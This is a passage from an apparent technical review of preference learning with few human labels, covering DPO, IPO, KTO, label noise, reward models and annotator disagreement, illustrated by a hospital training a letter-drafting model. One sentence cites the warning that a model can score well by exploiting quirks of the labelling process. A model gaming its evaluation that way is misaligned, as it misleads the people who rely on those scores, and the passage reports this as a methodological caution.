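Whitfill and Slocum also use the amounts to argue against the Bradley-Terry model, but the model describes the randomness in repeated choices between the same two answers. It doesn't predict how many pairs in a dataset have large or small gaps. So it doesn't imply, as they say it does, that the amounts should follow a logistic distribution across the dataset, and the fact that the real distribution is more peaked isn't evidence against it.

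Their guarantee that payments lead to the best model assumes that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers. A hospital that would reject any model after one dangerous letter, however good its other letters were, doesn't value models this way.

### Graded comparisons

Graded comparisons, in which annotators say whether the winner is slightly or much better, are a compromise between a plain choice and a sum of money. In simulations, most of the benefit comes from the first extra grade. Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to work out the probability that one answer is better than another, then turned that probability into labels with two, three or five levels. They trained two small reward models on each kind and tested them on RewardBench:

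| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (better or worse) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels (with ties and "slightly") | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties added about 3.5 points, and adding "slightly better" and "slightly worse" added less than one. In a separate test with a fixed number of labels, replacing up to three quarters of the clear preferences with ties had little effect on accuracy, but a model trained only on ties learned nothing useful. These results support keeping ties in the training data.

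However, the simulated annotators all used the grades correctly. Liu and colleagues' theory also assumes that grades are right on average, so that a pair's average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Real annotators use grades in very different ways. In *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people compared videos made by six AI models and marked each winner as slightly, clearly or much better. The share of winners that each annotator marked "much better" ranged from 5.2% to 62.6%. Some annotators saw only part of the set, but the share still ranged from 5.2% to 56.5% among the three who judged all 750 pairs.

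Grading how much better one option is brings back the differences in how people use a scale, which plain comparisons remove. Suppose a developer multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, as Wang and colleagues did. Of the three people who judged every video pair, the one who used "much better" most often would have about 40% more influence per comparison than the one who used it least. Inbasekar and colleagues avoid this in their human ranking by ignoring the grades and counting only which side won.

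Multiplying the loss can still help if the grades are consistent enough. It produced one of Wang and colleagues' best results, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same loss for its reward models. But a fixed set of weights limits how much a serious error can count. With a maximum weight of 3, the medical error outweighs two slight differences in style but not four.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the grades and compare them only within one annotator's work. If someone calls one winner clearly better and another slightly better, the reward model should give the first pair a larger gap. It doesn't matter how that person's "clearly" relates to anyone else's. For two such pairs with reward gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first preference is the stronger one, the loss is:

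loss = −log [ e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) ] − log [ e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1) ]

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, so the loss also rises if the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. If the model gives the stronger preference a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. If it swaps the two gaps, the loss is 1.53. For a pair with no other to compare it with, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix graded and ungraded data.

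In principle, ranking the gaps in this way supplies the information that Whitfill and Slocum found missing. An annotator who says the medical correction matters more than the improvement in style has compared two improvements without putting a number on either. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough such comparisons determine all the rewards once the scale's zero and unit are chosen.

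In practice, the grades helped little. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these grades raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points over the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which could be chance (p = 0.414). The researchers suggest the gain was small because people's reports of their preference strength are noisy and because the uneven mix of slight and clear labels limited how many pairs the method could rank against each other. Annotators' response times, which tend to be shorter when a preference is strong, were not a useful signal in this dataset either.

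Agreement among annotators worked much better as a measure of strength. Each pair in MultiPref has four annotations, and Kaufmann and colleagues gained 3.0 points by using the agreement among them. The method also matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs. But a project that collects only one judgement per pair would have to pay for several to get this signal, so using fewer pairs wouldn't necessarily reduce the total amount of annotation.

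Annotators can also all agree about a difference that matters little. All four might prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, just as all four would prefer the one without the medical error. Liu and colleagues suggest that "slightly better" should mean that three quarters of the population would prefer the answer, but this also measures agreement rather than importance. Such labels can help a reward model predict which answer people will choose, but it can't learn from them which mistakes matter most. For that, the hospital would have to ask its doctors how serious each difference is, using grades or amounts that they all understand the same way.

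## Does direct preference optimization work with few labels?

The hospital that collected 200 comparisons probably compared each of 200 pairs of letters once, so the preferred letter in every pair has won 100% of the time. DPO's main weakness when labels are few is that it fits this 100% as it would fit any other win rate.

To see why, write h for the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss:

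h = log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

Here h is the natural log of the factor by which training raises the model's odds of writing A rather than B. DPO predicts that an annotator prefers A with probability σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function. For a pair on its own, the loss is lowest when this prediction equals A's share of the wins. If A won three comparisons out of four, σ(βh) should be ¾, so h = ln 3 / β. At β = 0.1, h is about 11, and the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A developer who finds this too large can increase β, since at β = 1 the factor is 3.

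If A won its only comparison, σ(βh) should be 1, which no finite h can achieve. The loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer limits how far the model should move.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. In their example, 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If the first few labels all favour A, the best fit gives B a probability of zero. With a single label, the best fit always rules out one of the two answers, and 20% of the time it rules out the one that most people prefer. Repeating the comparison helps only slowly, since three labels on such a pair all agree 52% of the time and five all agree 33% of the time.

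Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained a toy model that could give only three answers, using one comparison for each pair. One answer won both of its comparisons, and DPO gave it all the probability at every penalty strength they tried. DPO also drives the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. They expect this second case to be much more common in practice, because many answers in a small dataset appear only once.

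Real training is less extreme, partly because the model fits every pair with the same parameters. If long letters win some comparisons and lose others, the model can't fit them all by favouring length without limit. But a large model can memorize 200 pairs more easily than 200,000, so shared parameters protect least when labels are scarce.

The other protection is that training runs for a limited number of steps. DPO's gradient on a pair is scaled by σ(−βh), which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when βh reaches 2 and to 0.007 when it reaches 5. For a pair trained on its own in small steps, raising βh to 4 takes about seven times as many steps as raising it to 2, and raising it to 6 takes about 49 times as many.

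### What each repair changes

Early stopping uses this slowdown. It doesn't require a new loss, but the size of the gap then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Developers usually choose when to stop by testing the model on held-out comparisons. If the hospital holds out 50 of its 200 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is too large to distinguish most stopping points.

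Label smoothing changes the loss, treating every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

For a single label, the loss is now lowest when σ(βh) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the minimum is at h = ln 9 / β, which is finite and so depends on β again.

IPO starts from what training should maximize. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the usual penalty. On that scale, raising a win rate from 98.2% to 99.3% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and a win rate of 100% is worth infinitely much. IPO maximizes the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss is a squared error:

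loss = (h − 1 / (2τ))²

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in DPO. At τ = 0.1 the target for h is 5, and raising h above 5 increases the loss. Cardinal DPO uses the same kind of squared error, but its target is the amount an annotator would pay.

Noise-corrected DPO, or rDPO, has a different purpose. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share ε of labels has been flipped at random. Flips make people look less decided than they are. If 90% prefer A and a tenth of the labels flip, A wins only 82% of the time. Their loss undoes this on average:

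loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε)

The rDPO loss differs from label smoothing only in the division and the sign of the second term, but it widens the gap between two answers instead of narrowing it. For a single label, this makes the original problem worse. With ε = 0.1, rDPO's push on the pair never falls below 0.125, so the gap keeps growing at a steady rate, whereas under DPO its growth slows.

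The table shows how much the best fit multiplies the odds of A over B for one pair. The smoothing and rDPO rows use β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

| Loss | A won 3 of 4 comparisons | A won its only comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 59,000 | No limit |
| DPO, β = 1 | 3 | No limit |
| Label smoothing | 4,800 | 3.5 billion |
| rDPO | 2.3 million | No limit |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 12 | 148 |

The figure of 3.5 billion shows that a finite target can still be enormous. At β = 1, it would be 9.

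Neither label smoothing nor IPO accounts for how many labels a pair has. Both move the model further when A wins its only comparison than when A wins three out of four, although three out of four is slightly better evidence that A is preferred. Someone who initially treated every win rate for A as equally likely would estimate it at two thirds in both cases.

With one label per pair, IPO also sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this pushes nearly equal answers too far apart and clearly different answers not far enough. This is a real drawback, but a developer with single labels and no other information can't tell which pairs are nearly equal and which are clearly different.

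Under simplifying assumptions about the model, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's error shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons and ε the share of labels that are flipped. To get the same guarantee as with no flipped labels, a project needs about 1.6 times as many labels if 10% are flipped and 25 times as many if 40% are. rDPO therefore suits a large dataset with many random errors, but not a small one. In the researchers' tests on film reviews and assistant dialogues with noisy labels, it performed better than plain DPO or label smoothing.

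Another approach is to train several models and favour answers that they all support. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) do this in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* by training DPO-like models on separate parts of the data and combining them pessimistically. A quirk in one label then affects only one model. But if the hospital trained four models this way, each would have only 50 comparisons.

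### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

The hospital might find it easier to have doctors mark each drafted letter as good or bad while they work. DPO can't use these labels because it needs comparisons between two letters. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a direct preference method that can. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

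For one answer, let u be the log-ratio log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The reference point z is the model's average divergence from the reference model. In its simplest form, the loss is:

good answer: loss = 1 − σ(β(u − z))

bad answer: loss = 1 − σ(β(z − u))

Training therefore has to raise the probability of a good answer by more than it typically raises the probability of the model's answers. KTO changes the model most when u equals z and less as u moves away from z in either direction, whereas DPO changes it most on pairs that the model confidently gets wrong. KTO is thus less sensitive to a mistaken label that strongly contradicts the model, but also slower to correct a model that is badly wrong. It doesn't solve the problem of the single label, because the loss for a good answer keeps falling as u rises above z.

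Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison in their data into one good and one bad example, and KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO did this with less information, since splitting a pair discards the link between its two answers. It also matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples, and it beat DPO in a test with only one answer per prompt and 72% less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

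KTO is most useful when a project can only get labels for single answers, as with an app that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also helps when one kind of label is rare, because a developer can give good and bad examples different weights. But these labels are absolute scores with two levels, so they also reflect each doctor's leniency and the difficulty of the prompt. Most letters about a difficult diagnosis might get a thumbs down, and KTO doesn't compare two letters about the same diagnosis to correct for that.

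### Choosing the best labels or having few

Several recent experiments seem to show that a small fraction of the usual data is enough. In most of them, researchers used labels or a trained reward model to select that fraction from a much larger pool. A developer who keeps the best 6,000 of 60,000 labelled pairs saves computing time but still has to pay for all 60,000 labels.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, looked for prompts on which a model's answers differ clearly in quality. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimated the chance that each answer would beat each of the others. If all five are equally good, every estimate is 50% and the variance of these estimates is zero. The variance approaches its maximum of 0.25 when most comparisons have a near-certain winner. Guo and colleagues prove that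 a prompt with low variance can have only a small effect on DPO training.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000, and on the whole set:

| Training data | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% of prompts | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| All prompts, end of training | 36.4% | 28.8% |

The full dataset peaked at 36.5% on AlpacaEval, so the selected tenth was at least as good. But the comparison didn't include a randomly chosen tenth, so we can't tell how much of the result came from choosing well and how much from the full set being larger than necessary. In a separate test with half the prompts, choosing by variance beat choosing at random by only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Guo and colleagues also call these labels human, but *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues,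 2025) describes UltraFeedback's annotations as based on GPT-4.

This method could still reduce labelling, because it selects prompts without looking at their labels. A project could pick 6,000 prompts first and label only those. It would need an existing reward model, though, and a general-purpose one might miss the differences that matter to the hospital's doctors.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, made a stricter selection. Mistral 7B wrote 54,236 answers, and three copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and conciseness. Yao and colleagues kept an answer as good if all three scores were at least 7 and as bad if all were at most 4, after small deductions for flaws. They also required the scores to be close together. Only 1,871 answers passed, and KTO trained on those:

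| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| KTO, 1,871 agreed answers | 7.50 | 57.3% |
| KTO, 1,871 random answers | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| KTO, 20,000 answers from a standard dataset | 7.25 | 54.0% |
| DPO, 10,000 pairs from a standard dataset | 7.08 | 54.9% |

MT-Bench contains 80 conversations, which GPT-4o scored, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Training on the same number of random answers, a control that Guo and colleagues' test lacks, made the model worse on MT-Bench and hardly changed its IFEval result. The small dataset worked because the evaluators had rejected 52,365 answers. Even then, the gain on MT-Bench was slight, the model got worse at mathematics, and the same procedure did not improve a Llama model on MT-Bench. The experiment used no human labels, so it can't show how many human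 judgements a project would need.

Cleaning a preference dataset can help even when the dataset stays large. Djuhera and colleagues found that in four of five public datasets, a reward model scored the recorded winner higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They combined the best parts of all five into a dataset that was 30% smaller than the strongest one and gave better results.

### What to do with close pairs

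A project with few labels can't discard many of them, so it matters whether the difficult ones are useful. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Models trained on pairs with wider gaps performed better.

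One explanation is that when two answers are nearly the same, training that makes the losing answer less probable can also make the winning one less probable. Pang and colleagues therefore trained with DPO on the clear pairs first, then used supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the winning answer and doesn't use the losing one. According to AI judges, this worked better than plain DPO on all the data.

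The approach makes sense for small datasets because a wrong label does little damage when two letters are almost equally good. The model can learn from either one. But if both are bad, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write bad letters. Also, Pang and colleagues could sort their pairs only because every answer already had a score.

### Making a few labels go further

Since unlabelled pairs are easy to produce, a developer can use a small set of human labels to train an automatic annotator, which then labels a much larger set of pairs for DPO.

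Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used very small language models as annotators, with 125 million to 500 million parameters. They trained each one on part of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the remaining pairs. They then multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by the annotator's confidence:

weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

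Here p is the probability that the small model gives to its own choice. A choice made with 55% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one with 95% confidence gets 0.9. With 20% of the human labels, this method beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them. A model trained on thousands of people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes, which makes this result less surprising. But Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used another reward model to judge the results. In their main dataset, 20% is 34,000 labels, 170 times as many as the hospital has.

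*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) comes much closer to real scarcity, with 500 labels. Galatolo and Beloucif used them to train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads an answer (its activations), to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probe then labelled 50,000 more pairs for DPO. On a public set of assistant dialogues, the probe matched the human label only about 60% of the time, but human annotators agree with each other on about 63% of those pairs.

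They compared this with running DPO directly on the same 500 labels. An AI judge compared the answers to 500 prompts:

| Model | Probe method wins | Direct DPO wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 47.0% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38.0% | 37.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.2% | 30.2% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 33.8% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 27.6% | 30.4% | 42.0% |

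The probe clearly leads for two of the five models, and the differences for the other three could be due to chance. Direct DPO moved ahead for one model when it had 1,000 labels to the probe's 500, and for all five when it had 2,500. Using the probe to spread 500 labels therefore helps roughly as much as collecting another 500 to 2,000. The probe can't add opinions that the 500 labels don't contain, so if they come from two people, all 50,000 of the labels it produces will reflect those two people's preferences.

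Label smoothing helped the smallest model learn from the probe's labels, many of which were wrong. DPO on probe labels lost to DPO on 50,000 human labels 63% of the time without smoothing and 40% of the time with ε = 0.25. Its wins rose from 17% to 25%, so the drop in losses didn't come only from more ties.

Galatolo and Beloucif's results don't clearly support their conclusion that IPO tolerates noisy labels better than DPO. IPO with probe labels was competitive with IPO on human labels. But for all five models on two of the three datasets, it did worse than IPO trained on completely random labels. If random labels give better results than informative ones, something other than robustness must explain IPO's strong results. IPO's finite target is mathematically sound, but these experiments don't establish that it produces better language models from few labels.

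### Would a separate reward model need fewer labels?

A reward model has the same problem with single labels, because the best-fitting reward gap is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem does less harm when training uses a reward model. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite, and β then limits how far the language model moves in response. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it has no such regularization step.

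*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason. A reward model judges a finished answer, but DPO trains a language model that writes one word at a time, so it has to learn how each word affects the quality of everything likely to follow. If the doctors care only whether a letter states the correct dose, a reward model has a simple rule to learn, but the language model must learn which openings tend to lead to a correct dose.

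One theorem compares DPO with training a separate reward model in a simple case where the model writes two words and the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. But reaching the faster rate requires searching for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical when there are many. The proof that DPO can't do better applies only when n is at least on the order of d², or about a million comparisons in this example. The theorem gives a reason why DPO may need more labels, but it doesn't measure the difference for a small dataset.

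Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer. As the number of comparisons fell, a separate reward model learned both kinds of preference better than DPO's implicit reward did. This experiment tested only how well each method learned the preferences, not the text that a language model would write after reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on 200 comparisons could easily be poor enough to undo the advantage. When they deliberately limited what the reward model could learn, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training did better than RLHF.

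Galatolo and Beloucif's probe is in effect a tiny reward model. With 500 labels, learning the preferences separately and then running DPO on many automatically labelled pairs worked at least about as well as applying DPO to the labels directly. In Wang and colleagues' larger experiment, with roughly 7,000 comparisons, a separate reward model did better than DPO. A small reward model would also suit the hospital because it is quick to train. The developer can repeat the training many times with different comparisons held out and see whether the reward model has learned anything before changing the language model.

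## What changes when only a few people supply the labels?

The hospital can check whether a model has learned anything by holding out some of its comparisons, but this doesn't show whether other doctors would agree with what the model learned. That depends on how many people supplied the labels. If the hospital wants to know how long its doctors in general like letters to be, it may well learn more from 200 comparisons by fifty doctors than from 50,000 by three.

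The reason is that one person's labels resemble each other. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of labels, m is the number each person supplies, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes ρ as the share of total variation that lies between groups, which here means between annotators.

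For example, a developer could count how often each doctor picks the longer of two letters. If the average is 50% and individual doctors' rates typically differ from it by 11 points, ρ is 0.05. The table shows what 10,000 labels are then worth:

| Annotators | Labels from each | Equivalent independent labels | Typical error in the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 99 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 200 | 913 | 1.7 points |
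| 200 | 50 | 2,899 | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |

With the same ρ, the fifty doctors' 200 comparisons are worth about 174 independent ones, and the three doctors' 50,000 are worth about 60.

More labels from the same people soon add little. In this example, one person's labels are always worth fewer than 20 independent ones (1/ρ), however many that person supplies. By a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), one person would have to supply 19 labels to match 10 independent ones and 361 to match 19.

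Small panels are common even in large projects. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. On a question with a ρ of 0.05, labels from 20 people can't provide more information than 400 independent labels, however many each person gives.

Asking one AI model repeatedly is even less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings therefore provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

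### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every annotator supplies the same number of labels, though it is reasonable to use the average number when they don't. It also assumes that any two labels from one person are equally correlated, that different people's labels are independent, and that the annotators are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter.

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that nobody has directly measured this kind of correlation among RLHF annotators. If ρ were 0.01, the five people's 10,000 labels would be equivalent to 476 independent ones, and if it were 0.2, they would be equivalent to 25.

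ρ also varies within a dataset, depending on what is being judged. Doctors may disagree a great deal about how long a letter should be and hardly at all about whether it may state the wrong dose. Three doctors can then provide reliable evidence about doses, while the length of the letters will depend on those three people's tastes. If the hospital only wants the model to follow three senior doctors' standards, the correction doesn't apply, because the hospital isn't estimating what anyone else wants.

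Different people's labels may also be correlated, because annotators often work for the same contractor under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to groups of workers instead of individuals. With 1,000 workers in groups of 200, one label per worker and a ρ of 0.1, the labels are equivalent to only 48 independent ones.

Shared conditions can also bias the average, and the formula doesn't measure that bias. Suppose stress makes annotators 15 points more likely to choose a comforting answer, and a fifth of the labels come from stressed annotators. The average then shifts by 3 points, however many labels there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this effect of stress as a hypothesis to test, since most evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

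Comparisons don't solve these problems. They cancel out a doctor's leniency, but a preference for short letters still affects every choice the doctor makes. Comparisons can also make a dataset look larger than it is. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

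### Do models learn their annotators' habits?

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of language-understanding questions that crowdworkers had written. They trained BERT, a language model, on some workers' questions and tested it on questions from others. For OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy on questions from five unseen workers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size.

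To check whether the unseen workers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out the most productive workers one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of each worker's questions into the training data while keeping its size constant. For two of the datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked information specific to each worker. There was little effect on the third dataset, which had 380 workers and about 400,000 examples.

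These workers wrote the text themselves, so the model could pick up their phrasing. Annotators who only choose between two answers leave fewer traces in the data, so the effect should be smaller. The InstructGPT developers tested this by splitting their roughly 40 contract annotators into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, a drop of about an eighth in their advantage over chance.

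That is a small loss, but the held-out people had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. The developers also hired separate annotators without screening them, and they too preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the earlier GPT-3. But these unscreened annotators came from the same suppliers, so neither test shows how well the model would suit people from elsewhere. Testing only with the original annotators would have been even weaker, and Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" because a model can score well by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

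Recent tests use more varied people. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a reward model on choices by 1,113 participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with people from 75 countries. The model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices made by 278 other participants. Without its accuracy on new choices by the original 1,113, we can't tell how much of the error came from testing on different people.

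In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants asked their own questions and compared answers, some of which used personal information. The ready-made Skywork-Reward-V2 models predicted participants' clear preferences 58.8% of the time on average, while a simple model trained on other participants' preferences reached 72.8%. A model can therefore predict the preferences of people it hasn't seen when its training labels come from similar people doing a similar task. Skywork's annotators may never have judged answers that used personal information, so the difference doesn't show that its panel was too small.

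In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much a label depends on who supplies it, using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of chatbot answers. On 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of those pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of the pairs.

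The 9.2% may have little to do with expertise, since one pair of crowdworkers would sometimes disagree with another, and MultiPref doesn't have enough annotators per item to show how often. Either way, the figure matters to a small team because it shows that when two annotators agree on a winner, another two may agree on the other answer.

These differences largely disappear in averages. Jha ranked six language models using the experts' labels and then the crowdworkers', and the two rankings were identical. But the models were fairly far apart in quality, and Jha estimates that with ten models, at least one would change places 86% of the time. Even when the ranking is stable, the individual labels used to train a reward model can be unreliable.

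### Three explanations for an even split

When annotators disagree, a developer needs to know whether they would still disagree if they judged the same answers again. Suppose 1,000 doctors each choose once between letters A and B, with no option to declare a tie, and 500 choose A. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations that would produce this result. Every doctor may be unsure and as likely to choose A as B on any occasion. Half may always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. Or every doctor may consider the letters equally good and pick one at random because the form requires a choice.

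| Situation | One forced choice each | Same doctor, asked twice, disagrees | Two different doctors disagree | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure (noise) | 50% choose A | 50% | 50% | None |
| Two opposed groups | 50% choose A | 0% | 50% | None |
| Hidden ties | 50% choose A | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The developer should respond differently to each case. Noise averages out over many similar pairs, opposed groups may need different models, and tied letters are both acceptable. But one anonymous choice per doctor gives the same data in all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on such data can reliably tell them apart, and collecting a million choices instead of 1,000 wouldn't help.

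The table also shows that the developer needs to both ask the same people again and allow ties to tell the three situations apart. Asking again separates opposed groups from hidden ties and noise, and allowing ties separates hidden ties from noise.

### Measuring persistent disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues measure the disagreement that would remain if doctors judged the same question again. They score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. A doctor's leaning is the average score they would give if they could answer the same question many times. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of these leanings across doctors. It is 0 when all doctors have the same leaning and 1 when half always choose A and half always choose B.

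If a doctor's leaning is m, two answers from that doctor differ with probability (1 − m²)/2. If the average leaning is μ, answers from two different doctors differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Averaging the first expression over all doctors and subtracting it from the second gives:

different-person disagreement − same-person disagreement = τ / 2

Suppose two different doctors disagree 40% of the time, and a doctor who is asked the same question twice gives different answers 15% of the time. The gap is 25 points, so τ is 0.5. Without the repeated questions, we would know only that τ is between 0 and 0.8.

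This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent given the doctor's leaning. A doctor who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, which makes τ too high. The same happens when a doctor always picks the left-hand letter when unsure, unless the developer swaps the positions the second time. Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people resolve hidden ties with a fair coin toss, and they tested their method only on artificial data.

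A high τ doesn't show that people have different values, either, because a doctor who misread the instructions would make the same mistake every time.

A small team can't collect enough labels to classify individual questions with this method. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated answers to classify one question with 95% confidence when both τ and the share of ties are at least 0.2 away from the thresholds for acting on them. The guarantee is conservative, but a small team will still have to average over many questions, which shows how much persistent disagreement there is overall but not which questions it occurs on.

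### How often people change their minds

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. Strong preferences were more stable, as expected, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

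The participants could also answer "about the same", so some who didn't repeat their preference may have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer. Each person judged answers to their own questions, so there is no figure for different people to compare with, and we can't calculate τ.

Other judgements may be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pair in reverse order, they gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. Rating similarity is a different task from judging preference, so a project should measure repeatability on its own task.

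Forcing annotators to pick a winner when they see a tie can also create a lot of apparent disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas with ties allowed. They gave the same answer only 44% of the time but picked opposite winners just 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one person chose a winner and the other called a tie. If ties had not been allowed and they had picked at random instead, they would have chosen opposite winners at least 33% of the time.

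Inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no settled opinion and invent an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Having fewer annotators would change some close verdicts anyway, but such a large shift in the averages suggests that the inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction.

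### Why annotators disagree

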